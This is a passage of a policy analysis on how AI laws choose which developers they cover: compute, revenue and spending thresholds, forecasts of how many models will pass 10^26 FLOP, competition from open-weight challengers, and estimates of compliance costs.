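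The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants lawmakers to stop relying on compute and cost thresholds to protect start-ups. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue that lawmakers wrongly assume anyone who can build an expensive model must be a large company. A costly building project usually has a large developer behind it, but small AI teams raise a lot of money specifically to spend on training. Regulating these teams like technology giants, they say, puts them further behind the large companies they compete with.

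Appenzeller and Perault also object that fixed compute thresholds go out of date as computers improve. Their example is a 2023 proposal by the campaign group Pause AI to require government approval for any model above one billion parameters. Two years later, open models had up to 670 billion. The example supports their objection, but one billion parameters was already low in 2023. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP started near the frontier, so ordinary developers will take longer to reach it.

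A revenue test, by contrast, exempts a company until its sales pass the threshold, when it can presumably afford lawyers and auditors. The test also limits compliance costs as a share of revenue. If compliance cost each covered company $10 million a year, a company just above a $500 million threshold would pay 2% of its revenue, and companies with higher revenue would pay a smaller share.

That is a good argument for some revenue threshold, but a16z wants a very high one. Appenzeller and Perault suggest borrowing from proposals aimed at the largest internet platforms, such as a bill in Congress with a $550 billion cutoff. They also think a Texas proposal of $100 billion would probably separate start-ups from larger firms, and they criticise a Colorado proposal of $5 million as too low. A $100 billion threshold would exempt even a large developer with $65 billion in revenue. The $500 million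 threshold in the state laws already exempts most companies that could plausibly claim to be start-ups.

A pure revenue test would exempt a laboratory that has trained a very dangerous model but sells nothing. The state laws address this reasonably well by keeping basic duties for every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue.

Revenue thresholds can also misclassify a newcomer. If a carmaker with $30 billion in revenue trained its first frontier model, SB 53 would give it the same duties as the leading laboratories from the start, even though it is a challenger in AI. The carmaker could afford those duties, so the harm to competition would be small. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids this problem by counting only revenue from the AI system itself, but that also exempts a technology giant's new system until it earns $500 million a year.

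The same bill could cover companies that have never trained a model. It applies to operators of a qualifying system, including anyone who builds that system into a product, offers it to others and earns enough from it. A successful application company could therefore need a way to shut down a model it rents from someone else.

### The case for regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also dislike compute thresholds, in their case because they think training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Shortly after the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which uses reinforcement learning to reason before it answers and improves when given more time to think. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics even though it almost certainly fell below the SB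 1047 threshold.

Some risks also have little to do with any one model. A developer might fail to guard a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its internal systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate the company as a whole, as American law often does with banks. They contrast this with drug regulation, in which regulators approve each product separately. That approach suits drugs because they take years to develop and don't change after they leave the factory, whereas AI models change constantly.

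One proposal's sample trigger covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Its proponents expect it to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do. Courts and regulators already have ways of treating firms under common control as one, which could keep a company from avoiding the trigger by splitting into subsidiaries. The proponents admit that the approach could miss dangerous models from smaller developers if the capabilities that make those models dangerous become widespread.

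Ball and Ramakrishnan also claim that a high enough spending threshold leaves start-ups alone and reduces the pressure towards a concentrated market. It does leave most start-ups alone, but these are not the ones most likely to challenge the leaders.

Two hypothetical developers illustrate the difference. The start-up has $20 million in annual revenue, spends $1.2 billion this year on AI research and development, and trains one model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost of $350 million. The large company has $50 billion in annual revenue, spends $5 billion on AI research and development, and trains ten models just below 10^26 FLOP at about $70 million each.

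| Trigger | Does it cover the start-up? | Does it cover the large company? |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | Yes | No |
| 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of compute for the model | Yes | No |
| 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue, as in the state laws | Light duties only | No |
| $500 million in revenue alone | No | Yes |
| $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Yes | Yes |
| $5 million of compute for the model and $100 million for all models in 12 months | Yes | Yes |
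| $100 million of compute for the system and $500 million in revenue from it | No | No |

The $5 million and $100 million figures come from Michigan's H.B. 4668, which CSIS describes as far from final approval. The bill would add up the compute cost of a developer's models, so a company couldn't avoid coverage by training many medium-sized ones.

Revenue is the only test here that exempts the start-up and covers the large company. The start-up could avoid a spending test by cutting its research budget below $1 billion, but it could hardly keep up with the leaders on that budget. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that up to 90% of the cost of developing a model comes before the final training run. On that estimate, a $100 million final run implies total spending of up to $1 billion. If most of that spending falls within one year, a $1 billion spending test covers nearly the same start-ups as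 the $100 million cost test that a16z objects to.

The state laws reduce the burden on the start-up but exempt the large company altogether, whatever its revenue, because it has no model above 10^26 FLOP. This gap may close as training runs grow, but until then a law with both a compute and a revenue condition can exempt large companies as well as small ones. The FRONTIER Act has the same feature in all three tiers.

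For competition, adding a revenue condition to a compute threshold seems to be the best of these options. It exempts challengers that have raised a lot of money but haven't yet earned much, which are the companies most at risk from a new fixed cost. A spending test is better if the main worry is that efficient training will let dangerous models fall below a compute threshold. Lawmakers with both concerns could use a spending test for basic duties and a revenue test for expensive ones.

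### Counting compute when several developers build one model

A compute threshold is easy to apply when one company trains a model from start to finish, but Appenzeller and Perault point out that this is becoming less common. One developer may pre-train a model on a huge body of data, another may fine-tune it on selected examples, and a third may add reinforcement learning. If developer A spends $10 million fine-tuning a model on which developer B has already spent $40 million, A's model could count as costing $10 million or $50 million.

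SB 53 only partly settles whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is covered. The law counts compute from later modifications toward the model's total, but it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". If a start-up adds 10^23 FLOP of fine-tuning to another company's open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the result is a frontier model, but the start-up used only a tiny part of the compute. The natural reading is that the start-up has no obligations under the law, though a cautious lawyer might advise it to publish a transparency report anyway.

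If three companies each contribute 4 × 10^25 FLOP to a joint model, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. On the same reading, none of them is a frontier developer, so nobody owes the duties. A regulator would probably dislike that result and try to avoid it, for example by treating the three as one developer.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines are clearer about fine-tuning. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

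Distillation is harder because the new model isn't a modified copy of the old one. Suppose a teacher model with one trillion active parameters took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Generating one trillion tokens of text with it takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. Training a student model with ten billion parameters on that text then takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6ND formula.

The student model's compute is 6 × 10^22 FLOP if only its own training counts, and about 2 × 10^24 if generating its training text counts too. It passes 10^26 only if the teacher model's training counts as well. The AI Act's preamble counts compute used to generate synthetic data. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, and it seems not to count the teacher's training, because the student doesn't modify the teacher. Distillation therefore lets challengers build capable models while staying exempt. It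 does the same for incumbents, whose small models often learn from their large ones.

Whether a dollar threshold covers a developer also depends on which costs the law counts. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final training step for one of DeepSeek's distilled models, which started from Meta's Llama, cost less than $1,000. If all the related research at Meta and DeepSeek counted, they think the figure would be closer to $1 billion. They use the example to show that cost tests could cover small developers, but it also shows that a narrow definition of cost would exempt them. Much of the danger to start-ups therefore comes from the definition rather than the threshold itself.

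Ball and Ramakrishnan add several cases that would trouble even a single developer:

- A training run fails and restarts from an earlier saved version. The repeated work might count once or twice.
- A developer tries an experimental technique that doesn't improve the model. Its compute may or may not count.
- A model keeps learning after release, so its training never clearly ends.
- A covered model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. The law might treat the new model as covered because of where the design came from.

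They think these questions can be answered, but that states may answer them differently, so a model could count as a frontier model in one state and not in another. Developers near the threshold would also have reason to choose whichever counting method keeps them below it, and regulators would have to audit training records to catch them.

This uncertainty affects some developers more than others. A laboratory that trains at 10^27 FLOP is over the threshold whether or not its failed runs count. For a challenger at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, those runs could determine whether it is covered, so it may have to pay for legal advice or cut its training short to be safe. A challenger that builds on another developer's model may not have the figures it needs, since the original developer has no obvious reason to share them.

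Revenue is much easier to measure than training compute, because companies already keep accounts. Spending is harder to measure than revenue but easier than compute. If the same chips train models at night and serve customers during the day, for example, accountants would have to decide how much of a data centre's cost to count as research. But a developer can work this out from its own books, without asking another company how it trained its model.

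## Do only a handful of firms train at frontier scale, and will that last?

Defenders of compute thresholds argue that licensing would do little to entrench incumbents, because a licence can only keep out developers that would otherwise have trained above the threshold. If almost no one can raise the money or get the chips for a training run that large, the market already excludes nearly everyone, and a licence would exclude few more.

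The reply is right that few firms train above 10^26 FLOP today, although the public data are poor. Forecasts suggest that many more models will cross the threshold by 2028, so the reply is weaker for the next few years. It also leaves out competitors that train far below the threshold and still do well.

### How many developers have crossed the thresholds

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, lists 33 models that it thinks took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. They come from 12 developers. OpenAI has eight of the models, Google six and Anthropic five. The other 14 come from xAI, Meta, Mistral, Inflection, Nvidia, the Chinese companies ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu AI, and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

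The list stops in mid-2025, so 12 is a minimum. Later data from Epoch AI add Alibaba as the 13th developer, with an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen3-Max. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI is probably the 14th. Its Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, has 104 billion active parameters, so by the 6ND formula it passes 10^25 FLOP at about 16 trillion training tokens. Its much smaller predecessor, Kimi K2, already used 15.5 trillion (Kimi Team, 2025), and K3 very probably used more.

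Only two of the 12 developers have a model on the list above 10^26 FLOP. The estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3 is fairly solid, but the estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is speculative, and Epoch AI's range for it starts at 5 × 10^25, below the threshold. As of September 2026, the largest known training run was still xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch estimates used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

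More than two developers have almost certainly trained a model with over 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the new name for xAI) as the developers with the most compute. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a tenth of them could do 10^26 operations in 17 days. Having the chips doesn't prove that a company used them this way, but it would be surprising if any of the five had not crossed the threshold by now. Five is also within the range of an official American estimate from 2024, which was zero to 15 companies.

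Nobody outside the companies can do much better than this, because most closed developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch often has to infer it from benchmark scores. On models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold of 10^25, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Epoch also lists 22 models that it believes, but can't confirm, are below the threshold.

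Some of Epoch's estimates of training compute are very uncertain. Its "speculative" label means that a figure could be 30 times too high or too low. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, has this label, so the true figure could be anywhere from 2 × 10^24, well below the European threshold, to 2 × 10^27, far above the American one. Epoch's table has no estimate for leading closed models of 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Without information from the firms themselves, any exact count of firms above 10^26 FLOP is a guess.

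### What it costs to reach 10^26 FLOP

An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at its rated speed, and a large training run might get 40% of that. The run then takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours.

At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million, twice Heim and Koessler's estimate. A developer could finish it in three months with 32,000 chips.

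Newer chips don't necessarily make the run much cheaper, because their owners charge more for them. The cost falls only if speed rises proportionally more than rent. Suppose a newer chip performs 9 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the run takes 31 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $4 an hour, the run would cost about $123 million. At $5 an hour, it would cost $154 million, more than on the old chips.

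The final run is also the smaller part of the cost. If Appenzeller and Perault are right that up to 90% of it comes earlier, a developer would spend up to $1.4 billion in total. Abandoning one run halfway would add $70 million. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that developers spend so much on experiments because they want to be sure they have the right algorithm before they commit to a large run.

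Copying other developers' methods saves some of this money, but apparently not most of it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can learn from the leading developers.

A total of $140 million to $1.4 billion excludes universities and most start-ups, as the defenders say, but it doesn't exclude a start-up with rich backers, a large company from another industry or a government. It is also small compared with what the leaders now spend. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. At that quarter's rate, Anthropic spends $140 million in about 31 hours.

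This weakens the defenders' reply. Staying at the frontier takes enormous capital, but a licence would apply at the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which is now far cheaper to reach. Some developers who can't match the leaders' budgets could still afford to cross that threshold, and a licence could stop them.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

The gap between the threshold and the frontier should keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, a little faster than the fourfold growth Heim and Koessler estimated. The threshold also gets cheaper to reach. At the rate of chip improvement Heim and Koessler cite, the $140 million run would cost about $37 million four years later.

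Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models this will bring above each threshold. Their method has five steps:

1. They project the total compute available for AI. It grows by about 4.1 times a year, a weighted average of a published forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3, with random variation around it.
2. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to serving users, experiments and other work.
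3. They assume that the largest training run takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute.
4. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Each tenfold increase in size received roughly ten times as much compute in total. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took 90% of it.
5. They draw models at random in each size range until that range's compute runs out, and repeat the whole process 1,000 times.

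The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by the end of the year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by the end of the year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new models that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

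The fixed-threshold rows show cumulative totals, while the last row counts each year separately, so they aren't directly comparable. Subtracting one year's fixed-threshold median from the next gives a fairer comparison. About 17 new models would cross 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and about 34 in 2028, doubling the regulator's yearly workload, while a threshold tied to the largest run would cover about 15 in both years.

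The forecast counts models, but entrenchment depends on the number of developers. Epoch's list averages 2.75 models per developer. At that ratio, 24 models above 10^26 FLOP would come from about nine developers, and 81 from about 29. These developer counts are probably too high, because the leading firms will keep adding models to the total. But even half of 29 would be about three times as many as the five firms that have probably crossed the threshold so far.

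Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^25 FLOP was on course in mid-2025, when Epoch had already found 33 models above that threshold. Their forecast for 10^26 FLOP looks much less accurate. They expected at least 12 models by the end of 2026, but public estimates identify only Grok-3, Grok 4 and, less certainly, Claude Opus 4. Their median forecast also had two models above 10^27 FLOP by then, and none is publicly known.

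The largest runs have probably grown more slowly than expected, and developers have probably also stopped revealing their size. The missing estimates for 2026 could easily account for a dozen models. But Epoch's compute estimate for GPT-5 is almost the same as for the earlier GPT-4.5, and Transformer reports that the big companies have invested heavily in using compute more efficiently. If the slowdown is real, fewer developers will cross the threshold than the forecast implies, and the leaders may not be as far above it.

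Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. This roughly matches Kumar and Manning's forecast, but both use the same database, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

In Epoch's pessimistic scenario, investment stalls, only one or two developers keep paying for the largest clusters, and three models a year come close to the largest training run in compute. There are still 61 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. A threshold fixed at that level could therefore eventually cover dozens of models even if two firms control the frontier.

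### The next entrant matters more than the present count

Critics of licensing can accept that only about five firms are above the threshold and still object, because they are worried about the next firm to reach it. Kumar and Manning describe xAI, Inflection and Mistral as relative newcomers that joined OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the frontier. These three make up a quarter of the 12 developers on Epoch's list. If licences had been required at 10^25 FLOP, each would have needed one early in its life, though a count of frontier firms taken just before they arrived would not have included any of them.

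The small number of leading firms also makes each newcomer more valuable to customers, who gain more when a market goes from five serious suppliers to six than when it goes from 29 to 30. Having so few firms is therefore a reason to care about a rule that might deter one entrant, though it is also evidence that entrants are rare.

In principle, a newcomer with enough money can get the chips to train at frontier scale, and it doesn't have to buy them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies. Much of the world's AI compute is outside the top laboratories, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that new capacity is doubling every nine months.

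A new entrant may have to rent chips from a competitor. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google and Meta also train frontier models themselves. This concentration grew without any licensing requirement, so if new firms stopped entering after one was introduced, limited access to chips would be an obvious alternative explanation.

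### Competing from below the threshold

In their reply, the defenders also assume that a developer has to train at frontier scale to threaten the leaders. Open-weight developers are the best test of this assumption because they publish enough for outsiders to estimate their compute.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly ahead of it. The lag is the time since that date. The table shows some of the models involved.

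| Model | Release | Weights | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | Open | 4.4 × 10^24 | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Closed | No estimate | 158.2 |

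Kimi K2.5, released five months after GPT-5, scored within two points of it with about an eleventh of the estimated compute. At $2 per chip-hour, its final training run would have cost about $8 million. All three open-weight models in the table are below even the European threshold, and would have been far below a licensing threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

The four-month estimate is generous to open-weight models, however. Epoch's test resolves close scores in the open-weight model's favour, and the lag grows to six months if that model must score higher. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't practise on. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months. The leading laboratories may also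 have stronger unreleased models.

A challenger six or eight months behind can still win a lot of business. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. They say nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, so this is a recent change.

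Technical leadership is harder to win from below. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American, and Chinese models, which include most of the strongest open-weight ones, have trailed by an average of seven months. Epoch AI considers three ways for a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute to keep up:

- **Inventing better methods.** The leaders also employ excellent researchers, and they have more compute to test ideas with. Epoch doubts that poorer developers will innovate faster.
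- **Copying the leaders' methods.** Other developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But the leaders can copy too, and a new training run takes months, during which they move further ahead.
- **Training on the output of the leaders' models.** This might cut the compute needed by several times. It does little to help a developer overtake the models it learns from, and the leaders can withhold their best ones.

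Epoch concludes that the three together probably don't make up for a tenfold gap, while admitting that the evidence is thin.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is the strongest case against that conclusion. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* reports that the model ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of model intelligence, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Interconnects thinks training on the output of American models contributed little, if anything, to this. Moonshot credits architectural changes and better training methods and data with making K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2.

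But Moonshot also used much more compute for K3. Epoch's estimate for K2.5 implies about 30 trillion training tokens. If K3 was trained on the same number, it would have taken about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times as much as K2.5. It would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. The most successful challenger of 2026 is therefore probably above the European threshold and well below the American one.

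A licensing threshold of 10^26 FLOP would let a company like Moonshot follow the leaders closely and undercut their prices without a licence, but it would need one to overtake them by scaling up. If Moonshot's training compute grows fivefold a year from between 1 and 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, it will reach 10^26 in the second half of 2027. It could take longer, since the training compute of leading open-weight models less than doubled between DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and Kimi K2.5 in January 2026.

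### Too few firms to matter, or too many to be targeted?

These counts seem to leave the critics with a dilemma. If the licence covers five firms, all incumbents, it excludes nobody, but if it covers thirty, it is hardly a privilege for a few large laboratories and looks more like an ordinary industry rule.

This argument rests on the mistaken assumption that licensing affects all covered firms equally. A rule that covers thirty firms can still favour the five that got their licences first and already have the staff and procedures to keep them, while one that covers only five firms today can discourage a sixth. Entrenchment depends on how many developers will reach the threshold after the rule begins, and how likely the licence is to stop or seriously delay each of them.

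A licence's effect on competition changes as the frontier moves past a fixed threshold. In 2024, 10^26 FLOP was above every known model, so the next firms to cross it were bound to be mostly the leaders. A licence would have slowed them and perhaps helped everyone else. Once the leaders are well past the threshold and the challengers are just reaching it, the licence mainly affects challengers, in a market that still has few firms. This is the most dangerous period for competition, and for 10^26 FLOP it has probably begun or will begin by 2027. Later, when a training run at the threshold costs $37 million and dozens of firms can afford it, losing one of them matters less, but compliance takes a larger share of each firm's budget and the regulator may have a long queue of applications.

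A revenue condition like the one in the state laws would help in both later periods. Lawmakers could also tie the threshold to the largest training run, as in the last row of Kumar and Manning's forecast. A threshold set at a tenth of Grok 4's compute would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the American figure, so it would cover more models at first. If the largest run then grew fivefold in a year, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP and exempt many of the developers trailing the leaders.

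With a moving threshold, developers would need to know the size of the largest training run, which is usually secret, so the regulator would have to collect the figures and publish a number. Kumar and Manning also note that the choice between a fixed and a moving threshold depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute scale or from its closeness to the frontier. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help someone build a biological weapon in 2026, a similar model can probably still do so in 2028, when a moving threshold might no longer cover it.

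## What does compliance cost?

Available estimates of the cost of complying with frontier AI rules range from about $30,000 to $1.5 million, some per year and some per model. That is roughly 1% or less of the cost of a final training run at 10^26 FLOP, which is about $140 million. At the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the share could be 8% or more, because the run costs a tenth as much but requires almost as much compliance work.

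All of these figures are forecasts, and most come from people with a stake in the answer. They also exclude the costs of better security and later release dates, which could easily exceed all the costs they include.

### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

The most relevant official cost estimate comes from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 to carry out President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would have covered any American company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. It would also have covered owners of computing clusters that can perform more than 10^20 operations a second (about 100,000 H100 chips), so a cloud company could have owed reports without training anything.

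Covered companies would have notified the bureau every quarter. The bureau would then have sent questions, with 30 days to answer, about:

- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they kept them secure
- the results of any red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model do something dangerous
- anything else bearing on safety, reliability or national security.

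A company had 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven to respond to a follow-up question. After it stopped training at that scale, it had to confirm this for seven more quarters. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024) puts the maximum penalty at a $10,000 fine or a year in prison.

The bureau estimated that all this would take the newly covered companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, and that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. That is 333 hours each, or about two months of one person's work, if there are 15 companies, and 1,000 hours each if there are five.

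The bureau didn't convert the hours into dollars. At $101 an hour, the wage that a California assessment used for lawyers, 333 hours cost about $34,000. At $395 an hour, a market rate for contract software engineers, they cost about $132,000. Even the higher figure is less than 0.1% of the cost of a $140 million training run.

The bureau also certified that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses, because every covered company was well resourced. It defined a small business as one with up to $47 million in annual revenue, so a start-up with $20 million in revenue and a $350 million training run could qualify. The certification was therefore more likely to be right for 2024 than for later years.

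### Why trade groups thought the figure was too low

Three trade groups objected in October 2024. One of them, CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, wrote that the bureau "vastly underestimates" the time involved. CCIA wanted reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. Another, SIIA (2024), a software industry association, also wanted less frequent reports and worried about the burden on start-ups.

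The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) gives the most useful explanation. The Chamber had surveyed its members and argued that the reports would need input from the teams that run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them and forecast customer demand, with lawyers supporting each team. This explanation is plausible because collecting even a small amount of information from five departments often takes longer than writing it down.

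The Chamber also misread the estimate slightly. It called 333 hours the maximum per company, but 333 is the lowest possible average for 15 or fewer companies.

None of the three groups offered its own figure, and all three wanted fewer reports on behalf of members who might have to file them. Even if the true burden were ten times the official estimate, each of 15 companies would pay about $1.3 million a year at $395 an hour, slightly under 1% of the cost of a training run at the threshold. The dispute about hours therefore matters less for competition than its tone suggests.

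Some respondents wanted the rule to go further. In its *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, recommended expanding the quarterly reports and adding a confidential channel for workers.

As far as public records show, the rule never took effect. President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on, and a public tracker of federal rules lists the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as a proposal with no matching final rule. Nobody could therefore check the forecast of 5,000 hours against actual compliance.

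### Asking language models for an estimate

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) uses language models to estimate compliance time. Rinehart, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, told three models to act as compliance officers at a company covered by the Commerce Department's rule and asked each how many hours the first year of compliance would take. ChatGPT's estimate was 280 hours, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140.

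Rinehart concludes that official figures are probably too low, but for this rule that conclusion depends on Claude's answer. Of the other two answers, one is below the official 333 hours and the other is only 14% above it. His conclusion seems better supported for two sets of California privacy regulations he also tested, where Claude and Grok both gave far more hours than the state did.

This would be weak evidence even if the models had agreed. They had little basis for their estimates because they had never filed one of these reports and nobody had published records of how long filing takes. The proposed rule also includes the official total, which may have influenced the estimates if the models had access to it. Rinehart himself calls the estimates "heroic" and offers them as a gut check.

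His criticism of official estimates is more convincing. He cites a 2018 report in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 such estimates. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on their analysts' personal judgement. Because the errors went in both directions, the review is a reason to distrust the 333-hour estimate but doesn't show that the true number is higher.

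Rinehart also reports a dollar figure from Peko Wan, chief executive of the cryptocurrency payments company Pundi X. Wan told a trade publication that the rule could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Rinehart gives no calculation for this estimate, and Wan is an odd source for the costs of a frontier laboratory.

### The European duties

The European duties go well beyond reports, so they should cost more. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of evaluations and quality controls as well as documents. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, based its estimate on public data, interviews and prices in other regulated industries.

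For internal evaluations, it assumed five extra staff on San Francisco salaries. They would work for three months on a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. For external evaluations, it allowed for a second attempt in case the model failed the first. It put documentation and quality management at a flat €360,000, based mostly on a 2021 European Commission estimate for companies that sell high-risk AI systems.

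| Training compute | Internal evaluations | External evaluations | Documents and quality management | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1,414,000 |

Compute rises a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom, but the compliance cost rises by only about 70%. The cost is therefore nearly fixed, as critics worry.

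The Future Society nevertheless calls the cost negligible, at 0.07% of total investment for a model at 10^26 FLOP and 0.42% at 10^25. These shares are so low because total investment includes the price of buying all the hardware, plus a year of salaries and energy, which comes to almost €2 billion for a model at 10^26 FLOP. The organisation argued that capital is the real bottleneck, and that cloud companies often lacked clusters large enough to rent for such a run.

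This choice makes a big difference. A developer that buys chips can reuse them for the next model, so charging the whole purchase to one model overstates that model's cost. OpenAI and Anthropic now rent nearly all their hardware anyway. At $1.09 to the euro, the €1.4 million is about $1.5 million, or 1.1% of a $140 million final run. At 10^25 FLOP, compliance costs about $1.1 million and the final run about $14 million, so the share is 7.6% instead of 0.42%.

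A fair denominator probably lies between the two. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that a developer spends up to nine times as much on experiments and earlier work as on the final run. At that upper end, compliance costs fall to about 0.1% of the total at 10^26 FLOP and 0.8% at 10^25.

The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so low percentages helped its case, but most of its other assumptions raise its cost estimates. It noted that San Francisco salaries are usually two or three times European ones, and it estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's June 2023 draft, the most demanding version then under negotiation.

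But the final AI Act differs from that draft, and the detailed guidance came later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter of the July 2025 code of practice as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* says developers that follow the code should find compliance simpler and have more legal certainty. The Future Society's 2023 estimate could not have included the extra work or the savings.

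### California, New York and Illinois

The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) estimates the bill's cost to the state but not to developers. California's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff and outside consultants. Some of that work, such as reviewing incident reports, may now belong to the Office of Emergency Services.

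The Secure AI Project told legislators that the bill's requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", but it co-sponsored the bill and so had a reason to say this. The bill's listed opponents included CCIA, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a group of technology companies.

A rough calculation gives some idea of the costs under the three state laws, if we are willing to borrow figures from elsewhere:

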